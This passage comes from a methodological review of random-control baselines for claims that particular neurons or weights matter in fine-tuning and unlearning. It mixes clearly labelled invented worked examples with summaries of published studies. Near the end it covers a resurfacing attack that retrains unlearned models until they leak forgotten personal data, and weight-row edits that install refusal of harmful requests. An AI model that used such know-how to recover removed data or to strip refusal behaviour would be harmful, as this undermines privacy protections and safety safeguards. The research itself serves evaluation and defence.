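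The same caution applies to side effects. Lazaridis and colleagues tested each edited model on 500 questions from each of three general benchmarks. All twelve 95% intervals for the change in score included zero, which they describe as no statistically detectable regression. But E2B's score on one benchmark fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +1.6, so a loss of 8 points is still possible. They acknowledge the limited precision in the supplement.

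An equivalence test can support a claim of equality. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The two interventions count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin in both directions, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Using the figures from Lazaridis and colleagues, 5 of the 12 benchmark comparisons would pass with a margin of 5 points and none with a margin of 3. The paper's intervals are wider than necessary because they don't account for both versions of a model answering the same questions.

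For a localization claim, the equivalence margin should be based on the size of the effect being localized. If training the targeted set improves a score by 20 points, a researcher might decide in advance that a gap of less than 4 points over random sets would make the selection unimportant. The experiment must then be precise enough to test against that margin. In the earlier example with 12 random subsets and four targeted runs, the standard error of the gap was 2.9 points. The 90% interval extends at least 4.8 points on each side, so the experiment could not show equivalence within 4 points even if the observed gap were zero.

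Shi and colleagues face this problem in their independence test, where a circuit passes if the test finds no significant dependence. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often such tests miss a real dependence.

### Several models and several metrics

The chance that a selection ranks first by luck grows with the number of comparisons. A useless selection has a 77% chance of beating all five random edits in at least one of eight independent settings. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For eight tests at the 5% level, each p-value must be at most 0.00625, which requires at least 159 random draws per test. Five draws are too few to give a significant result under this or any similar correction.

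Zero p-values are especially harmful in multiple testing, because multiple-testing corrections leave them at zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, the p-value b/m will be exactly zero for about 30 of them.

Bonferroni's correction can be too strict when metrics are correlated. An alternative is to run the same random sets on every metric, rank all the sets, including the target, on each metric, and give each set its best rank. The researcher then counts how many random sets have a best rank at least as good as the target's. When metrics are correlated, the same few sets tend to come first on several of them, so this correction is less strict. The method is a version of one by Westfall and Young, and Hemerik and Goeman note that their own results can help prove the properties of such methods.

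A researcher making many exploratory comparisons may prefer to limit the expected share of false findings among those reported. Zhou did this by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 24 comparisons of building-assessment scores, and only one remained significant.

Choosing one primary metric in advance reduces the need for correction, but the paper should still report the other metrics. In E2B with thinking on, the selected edit reduced the number of answers that ended normally from 44 to 33 of 48, compared with an average of 42 under the random edits. The edit looks harmless if one counts only loops.

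### What to report

Comparing the target with only the worst random draw exaggerates the gap. Comparing it with the best draw is legitimate, because a target that beats the best draw beats them all, but the reader needs to know how many draws there were. If the effects are normally distributed, the best of 5 draws is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5. One of Zhou's criteria for accepting a set of neurons was that its effect exceed that of the best of three matched random draws per emotion, which a set no better than random would do one time in four.

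Zhou's study also sets a useful precedent by reporting enough detail for readers to check how closely the controls match the target. It gives the number of neurons in each set, their distribution over layers, their average absolute activation and the overlap between the sets. It also states that activation was matched to within 10%, using the nearest available neuron when none fell within that range.

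Each of the four control families gave p = 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 draws. Zhou also pooled all 80 draws to get p = 0.012. The separate p-values are easier to interpret, because the pooled one mixes four matching rules and so doesn't test the target against any single kind of control.

The table below shows this kind of report for the full comparison. The entries are invented and continue the earlier example of 100 neurons spread over five layers.

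| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Matching rule | Same number of neurons in each layer |
| Eligible pool | 15,000 neurons that are active on the search data, 3,000 in each of the five layers |
| Overlap with the target | Allowed; mean 0.7 neurons per draw, maximum 3 |
| Layer profile | 20 neurons in each of layers 4, 7, 8, 11 and 15, for the target and every control |
| Realized norm of the change | Target 4.1; controls median 3.9, range 3.6–4.4 |
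| Number of draws | 99, fixed in advance, with subset seeds listed |
| Every result | All 99 values in a data file and plotted as individual points |
| Target's effect | Accuracy falls by 11.0 points |
| Median and range of controls | 8.8 points; 5.9–13.2 |
| Target's rank | 13th of 100; 12 draws did at least as much damage, p = 0.13 |

A fine-tuning study should also report the number of training runs and the learning rates tried for each set. A study with more than one matching rule needs a separate table for each rule, because the same target can rank first against one kind of control and 13th against another.

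## Combining the controls in one experiment

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how the controls can be combined. A language model with 24 layers and about 450 million weights agrees with users who state something false on 60% of test questions. A search method ranks the model's MLP neurons by how strongly they seem to promote this agreement and selects 600 of them, in six layers. Training only those neurons lowers the rate by 18 percentage points, to 42%.

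### The claim and the controls it needs

Before drawing any controls, the researcher writes down the claim that training these 600 neurons reduces false agreement more than training 600 others would, and that the neurons' layers, the size of their weights and how far training moves those weights do not explain the difference. Each part of this claim needs a control.

| Control | What it shares with the targeted set | Rival explanation it tests |
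|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Number of neurons | Any 600 neurons would do |
| Layer-matched | Number in each layer | Any 600 neurons in these layers would do |
| Layer- and magnitude-matched | Number in each layer and size of starting weights | Neurons with weights of this size train better |
| Layer-matched, equal norm | Number in each layer and update norm | The targeted neurons only moved farther |

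The last control does not match weight size, so its result should be compared with the layer-matched row, two lines above it.

The magnitude control is worth including because weight size can affect how well a set trains. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model, on a sentiment task, changing the same number of weights each time. Training small weights gave the best accuracy, and training large ones did worse than training random ones. A search that selected neurons with small weights could beat a layer-matched control for that reason alone.

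### Drawing the sets

The eligible pool contains the neurons that are active on the search data, 3,000 in each layer. The search ranked all layers together, so it took more neurons from some than from others. (O'Brien and colleagues also ranked their chosen layers together.) The invented counts are:

| Layer | Eligible | Targeted | Uniform draw, average | Layer-matched draw | Average overlap of layer-matched draw with target |
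|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,000 | 60 | 25 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 90 | 25 | 90 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 3,000 | 150 | 25 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 13 | 3,000 | 180 | 25 | 180 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 3,000 | 80 | 25 | 80 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 3,000 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Other 18 layers | 54,000 | 0 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72,000 | 600 | 600 | 600 | about 25 |

Allowing the random draws to include targeted neurons keeps the rank test valid. If the neurons' effects are additive, an overlap of 25 neurons in 600 narrows the gap between the targeted and random sets by about 4%.

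For the magnitude control, the researcher sorts each layer's eligible neurons by the norm of their starting weights and divides them into ten equal bins, much as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* did with single weights. This procedure draws the sets:

```
for seed in 1 to 39:
    control = empty set
    for layer in 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18:
        for bin in 1 to 10:
            pool = eligible neurons in this layer and bin
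            k = number of targeted neurons in this layer and bin
            add k neurons drawn from pool without replacement
    check that control has 600 neurons and the right count per bin
    save control, seed and overlap with the targeted set
```

The same code gives the layer-matched control when each layer has one bin, and the uniform control when the whole model is treated as one layer with one bin.

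### Training and the norm check

Each neuron has 3,072 weights, so each set has 1.84 million trainable weights, about 0.4% of the model. The random sets may well be strong baselines, since Adewuyi and colleagues roughly matched full training with random subsets as small as 0.05% of a model's weights.

Pilot runs choose a learning rate for each kind of set from the same grid. Here they all settle on 10⁻⁵, which stays constant during training. Weight decay is zero, so it cannot shrink the frozen weights. (O'Brien and colleagues combined weight decay with gradient masking, which carries that risk.)

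The first three comparisons use the weights after 500 steps. By then the targeted set has an update norm of 2.0, but the layer-matched sets average only 1.2. For the equal-norm comparison, the layer-matched runs continue until they also reach 2.0, which takes about 1,000 steps. One step moves a set by about 0.014, so stopping at the first step past 2.0 keeps the norm within 1% of that value. The software then measures the norm on the stored weights and confirms that no weight outside the mask has changed.

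### The run budget

| Purpose | Sets | Runs per set | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots: four learning rates, two trials each, four kinds of set | – | – | 32 |
| Targeted set | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform random | 39 | 2 | 78 |
| Layer-matched | 39 | 2 | 78 |
| Layer- and magnitude-matched | 39 | 2 | 78 |
| Equal norm | The layer-matched runs, continued | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 268 |

With 39 random draws, the p-value is still 2/40, or 0.05, if one random set matches the targeted set's result. More draws would give a better estimate of the control's average, but running every set a second time helps the rank test more because it also reduces the training noise in the targeted result. Each run uses a new training seed, and the final comparison excludes the pilot sets.

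If 268 runs are too many, the uniform control is the best one to reduce. It should show the widest gap, so 19 draws are probably enough if the intervention must beat all of them. This removes 40 runs.

### When the constraints conflict

**A layer can have too few unselected neurons for a matched control.** Suppose that only 240 neurons in layer 13 are active, and 180 of them are targets. A random draw of 180 from those 240 would contain 135 targets on average, so the comparison would miss three quarters of any advantage the targets have in that layer. Lowering the activity threshold would enlarge the pool, but the added neurons would be nearly silent and make the control too weak.

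The better fallback is to target fewer neurons. The researcher keeps only the 60 highest-ranked targets in layer 13, so a random draw contains 15 of them on average, then retrains the smaller set of 480 neurons and limits the claim to that set. The paper should give the rule for dropping the other 120 and report the result for the original 600, so readers can see whether the smaller set works as well.

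**A magnitude bin may contain only targets.** Suppose a researcher splits the lowest bin in layer 13 into ten smaller ones to get a closer match, and all 30 neurons in the lowest of these are targets. Every control would then contain those same 30 neurons. The researcher can avoid this by merging that bin with its neighbours until at most half of its neurons are targets, but the control neurons will then have somewhat larger weights. The paper should report the average weight norm of both sets in the merged bin. If small weights train better, the mismatch favours the target, and a second analysis without those 30 neurons shows how much it affects the result.

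Researchers could also take the nearest available unit, as Zhou and Cui and colleagues did, or drop the target. Either rule is defensible if they choose it before seeing results and report how often they used it.

**Training a random set to the target's update norm may damage the model.** O'Brien and colleagues warn that training just a few neurons can easily go too far and make a model forget what it knew. Suppose training the random sets lowers the score on a general knowledge test by 4 points before the update norm reaches 2.0, while training the targeted set lowers it by 0.6. A comparison at 2.0 would then compare a working model with damaged ones.

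If the pilots show that random sets stay within 1 point of their original score only up to a norm of 1.4, the researcher can fall back on comparing both sets at 1.4 and claim nothing about larger changes. The paper should state the norm originally planned and show how general capability changed as the norm increased towards it. Dropping only the damaged draws would bias the control towards sets that train well, so it is safer to count each damaged draw as if it had matched the target.

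*Prune to Probe* (2026) switches off MLP neurons only during brief checks of whether a model should stop reasoning. It uses a stricter rule, rejecting any case in which the random interventions alone change the outcome substantially, even if the targeted ones change it much more.

When two constraints cannot both be met, the researcher should relax the one that matters less to the claim. In this study, they would loosen the magnitude bins before allowing the layer counts to differ.

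### Decisions to make before seeing results

The researcher makes these decisions after the pilots and before the final runs:

| Decision | Setting in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Primary metric | Fall in false agreement on 2,000 new questions, averaged over two runs |
| Conditions for a valid result | General test score falls by at most 1 point; the model still agrees with at least 90% of users who are right |
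| Order of controls | Uniform, layer-matched, layer- and magnitude-matched, equal norm |
| Tolerances | Exact counts per layer and bin; norm within 2% |
| Number of draws | 39 per control, with seeds 1 to 39 |
| Decision rule | p ≤ 0.05 and an average gap of at least 3 points; stop at the first control where either fails |

The second condition is needed because a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on false agreement. Zhou used a similar rule when steering a model's emotion judgements, rejecting any steering strength at which one emotion made up more than 80% of the answers. Every attempt to steer towards sadness failed this test because the model answered "sadness" for at least 98.6% of images.

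Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% without further correction. The stages a set passes also determine which claim it supports. A set that passes only the uniform control supports a claim about the whole procedure, including its choice of layers. The full claim requires the set to pass all four controls, so its p-value is the largest of the four p-values.

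*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tests whether a change in a model's activations that represents switching between two operations in one domain has the same effect in another. One example is taking the change that represents switching from "next number" to "previous number" and applying it to letters. Shan fixed 36 candidate transfers, the controls, the rule for choosing layers and the statistical tests before the confirmation data became available.

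Each measurement had 32 random changes as controls, and Shan rejected the case if any control's norm differed from the real change's norm at 16-bit precision. Five candidates passed on the first set of data and three on the confirmation data, but only one passed on both.

For the surviving candidate, the real change scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch to the new answer, while the random changes averaged about 0.03. A change taken from the wrong operation scored about 0.29, so roughly half the effect did not depend on using the right operation, which the random controls alone would not have shown.

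Shan also ran 1,344 interventions that should do nothing, and all of them had an effect of exactly zero. In masked fine-tuning, the equivalent is a run with an empty mask, which should leave every weight and score unchanged. Shan kept the plan in a private audit trail, so outsiders cannot check when it was fixed, as they could with a public registration.

A paper can also show where its plan changed. Yavuz first required a group of neurons to remove half of the model's preference for the correct answer, but none of the 4,096 subsets tested did so. Yavuz then adopted a threshold relative to the full group's effect, kept the failed result in the paper and listed the change in an appendix. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels its analyses by status, such as preregistered, exploratory or pilot, so readers can see which rules came before the data.

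It also helps to write the possible conclusions in advance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how to grade explanations of neurons, wrote conclusions for three possible outcomes before extending its pilot from 40 neurons to 400. Near misses also need a rule. When a feature fell below the main threshold, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reported it as a secondary finding and did not change the threshold.

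### An advantage that shrinks

In these invented results, the targeted set lowers false agreement by 18 points in every comparison, and all sets meet the two conditions for a valid result.

| Control | Average fall, in points | Range | Gap | Draws at least as good as the target | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 5 | 2–8 | 13 | 0 of 39 | 0.025 |
| Layer-matched | 12 | 8–16 | 6 | 0 of 39 | 0.025 |
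| Layer- and magnitude-matched | 14 | 10–18 | 4 | 1 of 39 | 0.05 |
| Layer-matched, equal norm | 17 | 13–21 | 1 | 12 of 39 | 0.325 |

The targeted neurons look more than three times as effective as neurons drawn uniformly at random. Matching the layer distribution removes 7 of the 13 points between them, so more than half of the gap came from which layers the neurons are in. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) found a difference in the same direction in pruned networks, where random masks drawn over the whole network gave lower accuracy than those drawn layer by layer.

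Matching weight size removes 2 of the remaining 6 points. Matching the update norm instead removes 5 of the 6. These reductions add up to 7 points, more than the gap itself, so they must overlap. One possible reason is that neurons with small weights also move farther in this training run.

The targeted set passes the first three controls but fails the fourth, so the full claim fails. The results support the narrower claim that training these neurons with this recipe reduces false agreement more than training other neurons in the same layers with weights of similar size. The researcher should add that random neurons did about as well once their weights had changed as much, though this took twice as many training steps.

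If repeated runs of the same set have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 90% interval for the last gap runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points. This is inside the 3-point margin fixed in advance, so at equal norm the choice of neurons made too little difference to matter by the study's standard. The targeted neurons may have moved farther because of their role in the behaviour, but this comparison does not test that.

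### Two other patterns

The same design could have produced different results. This table shows the invented gap, in points, for the study above and two alternatives.

| Control | Shrinking advantage | Advantage that survives | Advantage only at equal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Layer-matched | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Layer- and magnitude-matched | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Layer-matched, equal norm | 1 | 9 | 6 |

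In the second column of gaps, differences in layers, weight size and distance each account for a little of the 13-point gap, but 9 points remain when the update norms are equal. If the targeted set also beats at least 38 of the 39 random draws under every control, the results support the full claim.

In the last column, the targeted set and the layer-matched random sets both lower false agreement by 12 points after 500 steps. But the targeted set has moved a distance of only 1.0, while the random sets have moved 2.0. At a distance of 1.0, the random sets had lowered false agreement by only 6 points. The targeted neurons therefore have more effect per unit of distance, although training them works no better under this recipe.

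This does not support the original claim. The 2-point gap against uniform draws is below the 3-point minimum, so testing stops at the first control and the equal-norm result is exploratory. If the researcher had wanted to claim that these neurons need smaller changes, the equal-norm comparison should have come first in the plan. Confirming that claim now would require new random draws, training runs and test questions.

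The targeted neurons may act more directly on the behaviour, or much of the update in the random runs may consist of changes unrelated to it. Continuing to train the targeted set until its update norm reaches 2.0 would show whether its advantage lasts. If false agreement falls by much more than 12 points, the targeted neurons can reduce it more than random ones can at the same norm. If the reduction stays at 12 points, both kinds of set reach the same limit, but the targeted set reaches it with a smaller update.

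## What matched comparisons have found about localization

Much of the direct evidence on localization comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without harming the rest. Researchers can teach a model invented facts, and some have confined those facts to weights chosen in advance. This lets them separate where the model stores a piece of information from where an intervention works best, which localization claims often conflate. Hase and colleagues had already found that where a fact is stored is a poor guide to where ROME edits work best. The unlearning studies test whether the same is true of training.

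### Random value vectors against three search methods

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They taught these to two models, then tried to make the models forget 10% of them (the forget set) and keep the other 90% (the retain set). Three search methods ranked the value vectors by their relevance to the forget set:

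- Activations multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.
- MemFlex looks for vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that points in a different direction from their gradient on the retain set.
- WAGLE estimates how much each vector contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for likely damage to the retain set.

For each method, Lee and colleagues trained only the top 10% of vectors and compared the result with training a random 10%. They trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget answers relative to the starting model.

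More forgetting usually brings more damage, so comparing two runs at an arbitrary stopping point can mislead. The paper uses two measures that deal with this. Both mix the weights of the model before and after unlearning:

(1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models that have forgotten progressively more. Mixing is the same as rescaling the weight change after training, so the update norm at α = 0.5 is half its value at α = 1.

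AUES is the area under the extraction strength curve. Extraction strength measures how easily a model recites an answer. The software gives the model the question and the opening of the correct answer, and finds the shortest opening from which the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 30% of the answer, its extraction strength is about 0.7. Forget strength is 1 minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average on the retain set. The curve plots retain strength against forget strength, so AUES is higher when retain strength is higher at each level of forgetting.

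MU95 is the model's forget quality when its general utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value. Forget quality is a TOFU score that measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of a model never trained on the forget set. It is negative in all these experiments, and closer to zero is better.

| Trained vectors | LLaMA-3.1-8B, AUES | LLaMA-3.1-8B, MU95 | OLMo2-7B, AUES | OLMo2-7B, MU95 |
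|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean ± SD | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random average is the best value in every column, but some of the margins are tiny. WAGLE's AUES on LLaMA is within one standard deviation of the random mean, and the random results come from only three seeds. The table therefore does not support the claim that the search methods are better than random, and it is only weak evidence that they are worse.

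Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model in each run had forgotten nearly everything without collapsing. The random vectors needed a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, while Activations and WAGLE needed only 10⁻⁵ and MemFlex 4 × 10⁻⁵. The selected vectors may well influence the model more per training step, but on these measures that influence did not make the forgetting more selective.

The paper mentions no layer matching in this experiment and reports no update norms, so the methods may have gone wrong only in their choice of layers.

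Three follow-up tests with WAGLE on LLaMA gave mixed results. WAGLE was ahead of random by 0.005 on AUES when Lee and colleagues trained 5% of the vectors, and again when they switched to RMU, an objective that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget set. In a third test, which trained 80% of individual weights, it was behind by 0.004. On MU95 it was behind in all three, by 2.48, 0.20 and 2.14. (The third test is an odd one, because any two sets that each contain 80% of the weights share at least three quarters of their members.)

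### Planting the knowledge in a known region

A search method can fail because it looks in the wrong place or because the right place does not matter. To separate these, Lee and colleagues chose the place themselves:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set only.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They picked another random 10% from the remaining vectors.
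4. They ran unlearning twice, once on the planted region and once on the random region.

Only the planted vectors changed in step 2, so restoring their earlier values would completely undo the learning. A perfect solution is therefore guaranteed to exist in the planted region, but not in the random region.

The experiment covered five seeds and four unlearning objectives: NPO, RMU, WGA (which directly lowers the probability of the forget answers) and DPO (which trains the model to prefer "I don't know").

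| Model and objective | AUES, planted | AUES, random | p | MU95, planted | MU95, random | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 | −10.00 | −10.33 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 | −8.56 | −9.45 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA, DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 | −13.60 | −13.26 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA, RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 | −13.64 | −13.75 | 0.39 |
| OLMo2, WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 | −13.77 | −13.88 | 0.56 |
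| OLMo2, NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 | −14.33 | −14.19 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2, DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 | −13.52 | −13.62 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2, RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 | −13.62 | −12.95 | 0.57 |

The planted region did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about the number expected by chance. A smaller test on synthetic personal records, with NPO and three seeds, also found little difference (an AUES of 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the random one, p = 0.44).

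This design is a much stricter control than the first experiment. The two regions have the same number of vectors, and so the same number of weights. Both are drawn at random from the whole model, so their distributions across layers match closely without any extra step. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14,336 value vectors in each layer, and a random 10% takes about 1,434 from each, give or take 36. For each objective, both regions were trained at the same learning rate, but the paper does not report their update norms.

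Lee and colleagues also tried more direct supervision, training each region to reproduce, at every layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The random region matched those outputs about as closely as the planted one did. This is possible because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so changing some value vectors can offset a change in others that are active on the same inputs.

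### Why a high p-value does not settle it

The p-values in the table do not quite test for a difference between regions. For AUES, Lee and colleagues randomly swapped the points of the two regions' curves at each value of α. Those points all come from the same pair of runs, so the test is only of whether those two curves differ. A test of whether the regions differ would have to use seeds as the units of comparison.

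With NPO on LLaMA, the average MU95 scores differ by 0.89 in favour of the planted region, and the average absolute difference across the five seeds is 0.90. These figures can be this close only if the planted region was ahead, or practically level, for every seed. A paired t-test on the seeds would give a p-value of roughly 0.05, compared with the reported 0.31. One such result among 16 comparisons is unremarkable, and with NPO on OLMo2 the random region was ahead just as consistently, by 0.14. Paired tests would therefore probably not overturn the conclusion, but the high reported p-values are only weak support for it.

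The other problem is imprecision. The experiment is fairly informative on AUES, where a 90% interval for the planted region's advantage runs from about −0.02 to 0.01 for NPO on LLaMA, if the two sets of runs are independent. It is much less informative on MU95, where the interval for WGA on LLaMA runs from about −1.3 to 2.0. The planted region could therefore have an advantage as large as the shortfalls of 1.1 to 2.0 against random that counted against the search methods in the first experiment. The paper set no equivalence margin in advance.

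The result also has limits. In LLaMA, 10% of the value vectors is about 46,000 vectors with 188 million weights, which gives training a lot of room to find another solution, so a localization claim about 500 neurons could still be right. The planted knowledge is also artificial, because ordinary training changes all the weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose 10% partly because a region of that size learned about as well as the full model.

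Within those limits, the finding is a serious problem for localized unlearning, which is usually based on the premise that training the weights that hold the knowledge spares everything else. The researchers knew exactly which weights had learned the knowledge, and training them brought no reliable benefit.

### LACUNA and the missing random mask

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar idea in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal data of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, excluding those in the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all the weights. With 1% or 2% per group, the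 models did not memorize the data reliably. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

This design lets the researchers score a localization method against a known answer. They measure the probability that a random weight inside the forget groups' 15% shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. All three methods below scored close to chance, and none concentrated its changes on the weights that had learned the data. AlphaEdit, which descends from ROME, and MemFlex scored 0.500 or 0.501. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that does no localization, scored between 0.512 and 0.516.

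The paper compares these with OracleGrad, which is given the right weights and trains only those, raising the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The table gives the percentage of answer tokens in the forget set that each model still predicted correctly, and the change in its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Method | 1B, email | 1B, phone | 7B, email | 7B, phone | 7B, MMLU change after unlearning emails |
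|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 11.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 1.7 | 9.8 | 1.1 | −28.8 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 9.9 | −1.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 29.5 | +0.2 |

OracleGrad made models forget email addresses at least as well as the other methods did, but SimNPO did better on phone numbers. OracleGrad's clearest advantage over SimNPO was in the larger model, where SimNPO heavily damaged general knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that even a simple unlearning method works well when localization is accurate.

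The experiment shows that training the planted weights is enough. It does not show that those weights were needed, because OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its objective and in how many weights it can change, as well as in location. The experiment lacks a counterpart to Lee and colleagues' random region. The six groups use 30% of the eligible weights, so this control could train a random 15% from the remaining 70%, with OracleGrad's objective and a learning rate tuned in the same way.

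The two papers reach opposing conclusions but do not contradict each other. The control might fail in LACUNA even though it succeeded in TOFU, because in LACUNA the people to be remembered have their own weights, which OracleGrad never changes. In the TOFU experiment, the retain set had trained every weight in the model, so no region was safe to change.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Location might also affect how permanent the forgetting is, which AUES and MU95 do not measure. Boglioni and colleagues tested this with a resurfacing attack. They briefly retrained each unlearned model on other people's personal data, then prompted it up to 200 times for each forgotten item and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. OracleGrad leaked the least for email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO held up equally well, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in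 the larger model. Knowing the location therefore helped with email addresses, but any advantage was hard to see for the other two kinds of data. This test also had no random mask for comparison.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give the main positive evidence on this point. They trained components chosen by different localization methods, using a set of sports facts and CounterFact, a standard collection of facts for editing experiments. Some methods choose components mainly because keeping them preserves the model's output. The paper compares these with components from a known mechanism, here the one that looks up facts about a subject. Training the lookup components gave unlearning that held across more question and answer formats, resisted attempts to reteach the facts and had fewer side effects.

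Guo and colleagues compare localization methods, which helps in choosing between them. But the comparison does not establish that location explains the difference, because it is unclear from the abstract whether the competing sets had equal numbers of weights, lay in similar layers or moved equally far. Location could plausibly matter more for the outcome they measured than for the one Lee and colleagues measured. Repeating the planted-region experiment and then trying to reteach the facts would help connect the two results.

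### Accurate localization and the wrong intervention

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested the storage question and the intervention question in the same model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts either by changing its ordinary weights or by using LoRA, which adds a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a large one. They then used a localization score to identify which method had taught each fact. It distinguished the two methods with a result of 0.981, on the scale where 0.5 is chance, and correctly identified which was which in 17 of 18 blind pairs.

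They then removed 36 facts by each route, using NPO with the same data, steps and seeds and about 6 million trainable weights. LoRA worked better for 35 of them. The route that had stored the fact removed it better in only 17 cases (47%).

The 47% agreement between where facts were stored and which route unlearned them better is about what one would expect if half the facts went in by each route and one route almost always works better. LoRA may be a better tool for unlearning at this budget, wherever the fact is stored. The experiment matched the number of weights, but six million LoRA weights can alter whole matrices, while six million ordinary weights are a small part of them. The paper also does not report update norms. Localization could still have an effect if LoRA's advantage is smaller for facts stored in the ordinary weights. The paper reports a correlation of −0.23 between the storage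 score and LoRA's advantage, but over 36 facts this is compatible with zero. The experiment does show that someone who knew where every fact was stored, and chose the route accordingly, would have chosen wrongly about half the time.

A second part of the paper repeats the comparison in the first experiment by Lee and colleagues with more methods and far smaller sets. For Llama 3 8B, the budget of 6 million weights is about 0.3% of the value vectors. Qian and colleagues scored each run by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other abilities. The table shows the difference between several methods and random selection, on data derived from TOFU and on LACUNA. (The two datasets use different scales, so only the signs are comparable between them.)

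| Method | TOFU data, NPO | TOFU data, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAGLE | −0.132 | −0.291 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| MemFlex | −0.090 | −0.203 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| Projected Causal | −0.106 | −0.125 | +1.43 | +0.30 |
| GRAIL | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.51 | +0.55 |
| FILA | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.26 | +0.57 |

On the TOFU data, random selection beat seven of the nine other methods under each objective. This supports Lee and colleagues' first result, at a much smaller size. But on LACUNA, random selection came last under SimNPO and next to last under NPO.

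LACUNA scatters each group's data over individual weights at random, so these weights make up almost the same share of every value vector outside the last two layers, about 15%. The selected vectors therefore can't have beaten the random sets by locating the stored data, and the LACUNA columns don't show that localization succeeded. Something else must make some vectors better to train than others. It could be their activity or gradients, or their layers, since the paper doesn't describe matching the random sets by layer.

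The best place to intervene also depended on the training objective. Projected Causal ranked first of ten under NPO and eighth under SimNPO. The paper's own method, Intervention Score, uses gradients to predict how one step of the unlearning procedure would affect forgetting and other abilities. The sets it chose for NPO and for SimNPO shared about 14% of their combined members. The stored facts were the same in both cases, so a map of where they are stored could not have identified the best place to intervene for both objectives.

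Intervention Score beat random selection by only 0.003 and 0.002 on the TOFU data, and by 1.12 on average on LACUNA. Even on LACUNA, rankings could change with the seeds. With a third objective, the full version of the method led Projected Causal by 0.014 over three types of data, but trailed it by 0.861 in a rerun with new seeds.

### Rows that install refusal

The strongest evidence for particular units comes from an experiment without any training. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made chat models refuse harmful requests by setting rows of their weight matrices to zero. They used two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG), to measure how much each row pushed the model towards opening with a phrase such as "Sure" rather than a refusal. They scored each row by comparing this effect on matched harmful and harmless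 prompts and subtracting a penalty if the row mattered for ordinary language, then zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

The random control zeroed the same number of rows in each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three draws for each type of harm. For LRP, the table gives the share of 500 harmful prompts that the model refused.

| Type of harm | Rows zeroed | Selected rows | Random rows, mean | Random rows, highest |
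|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
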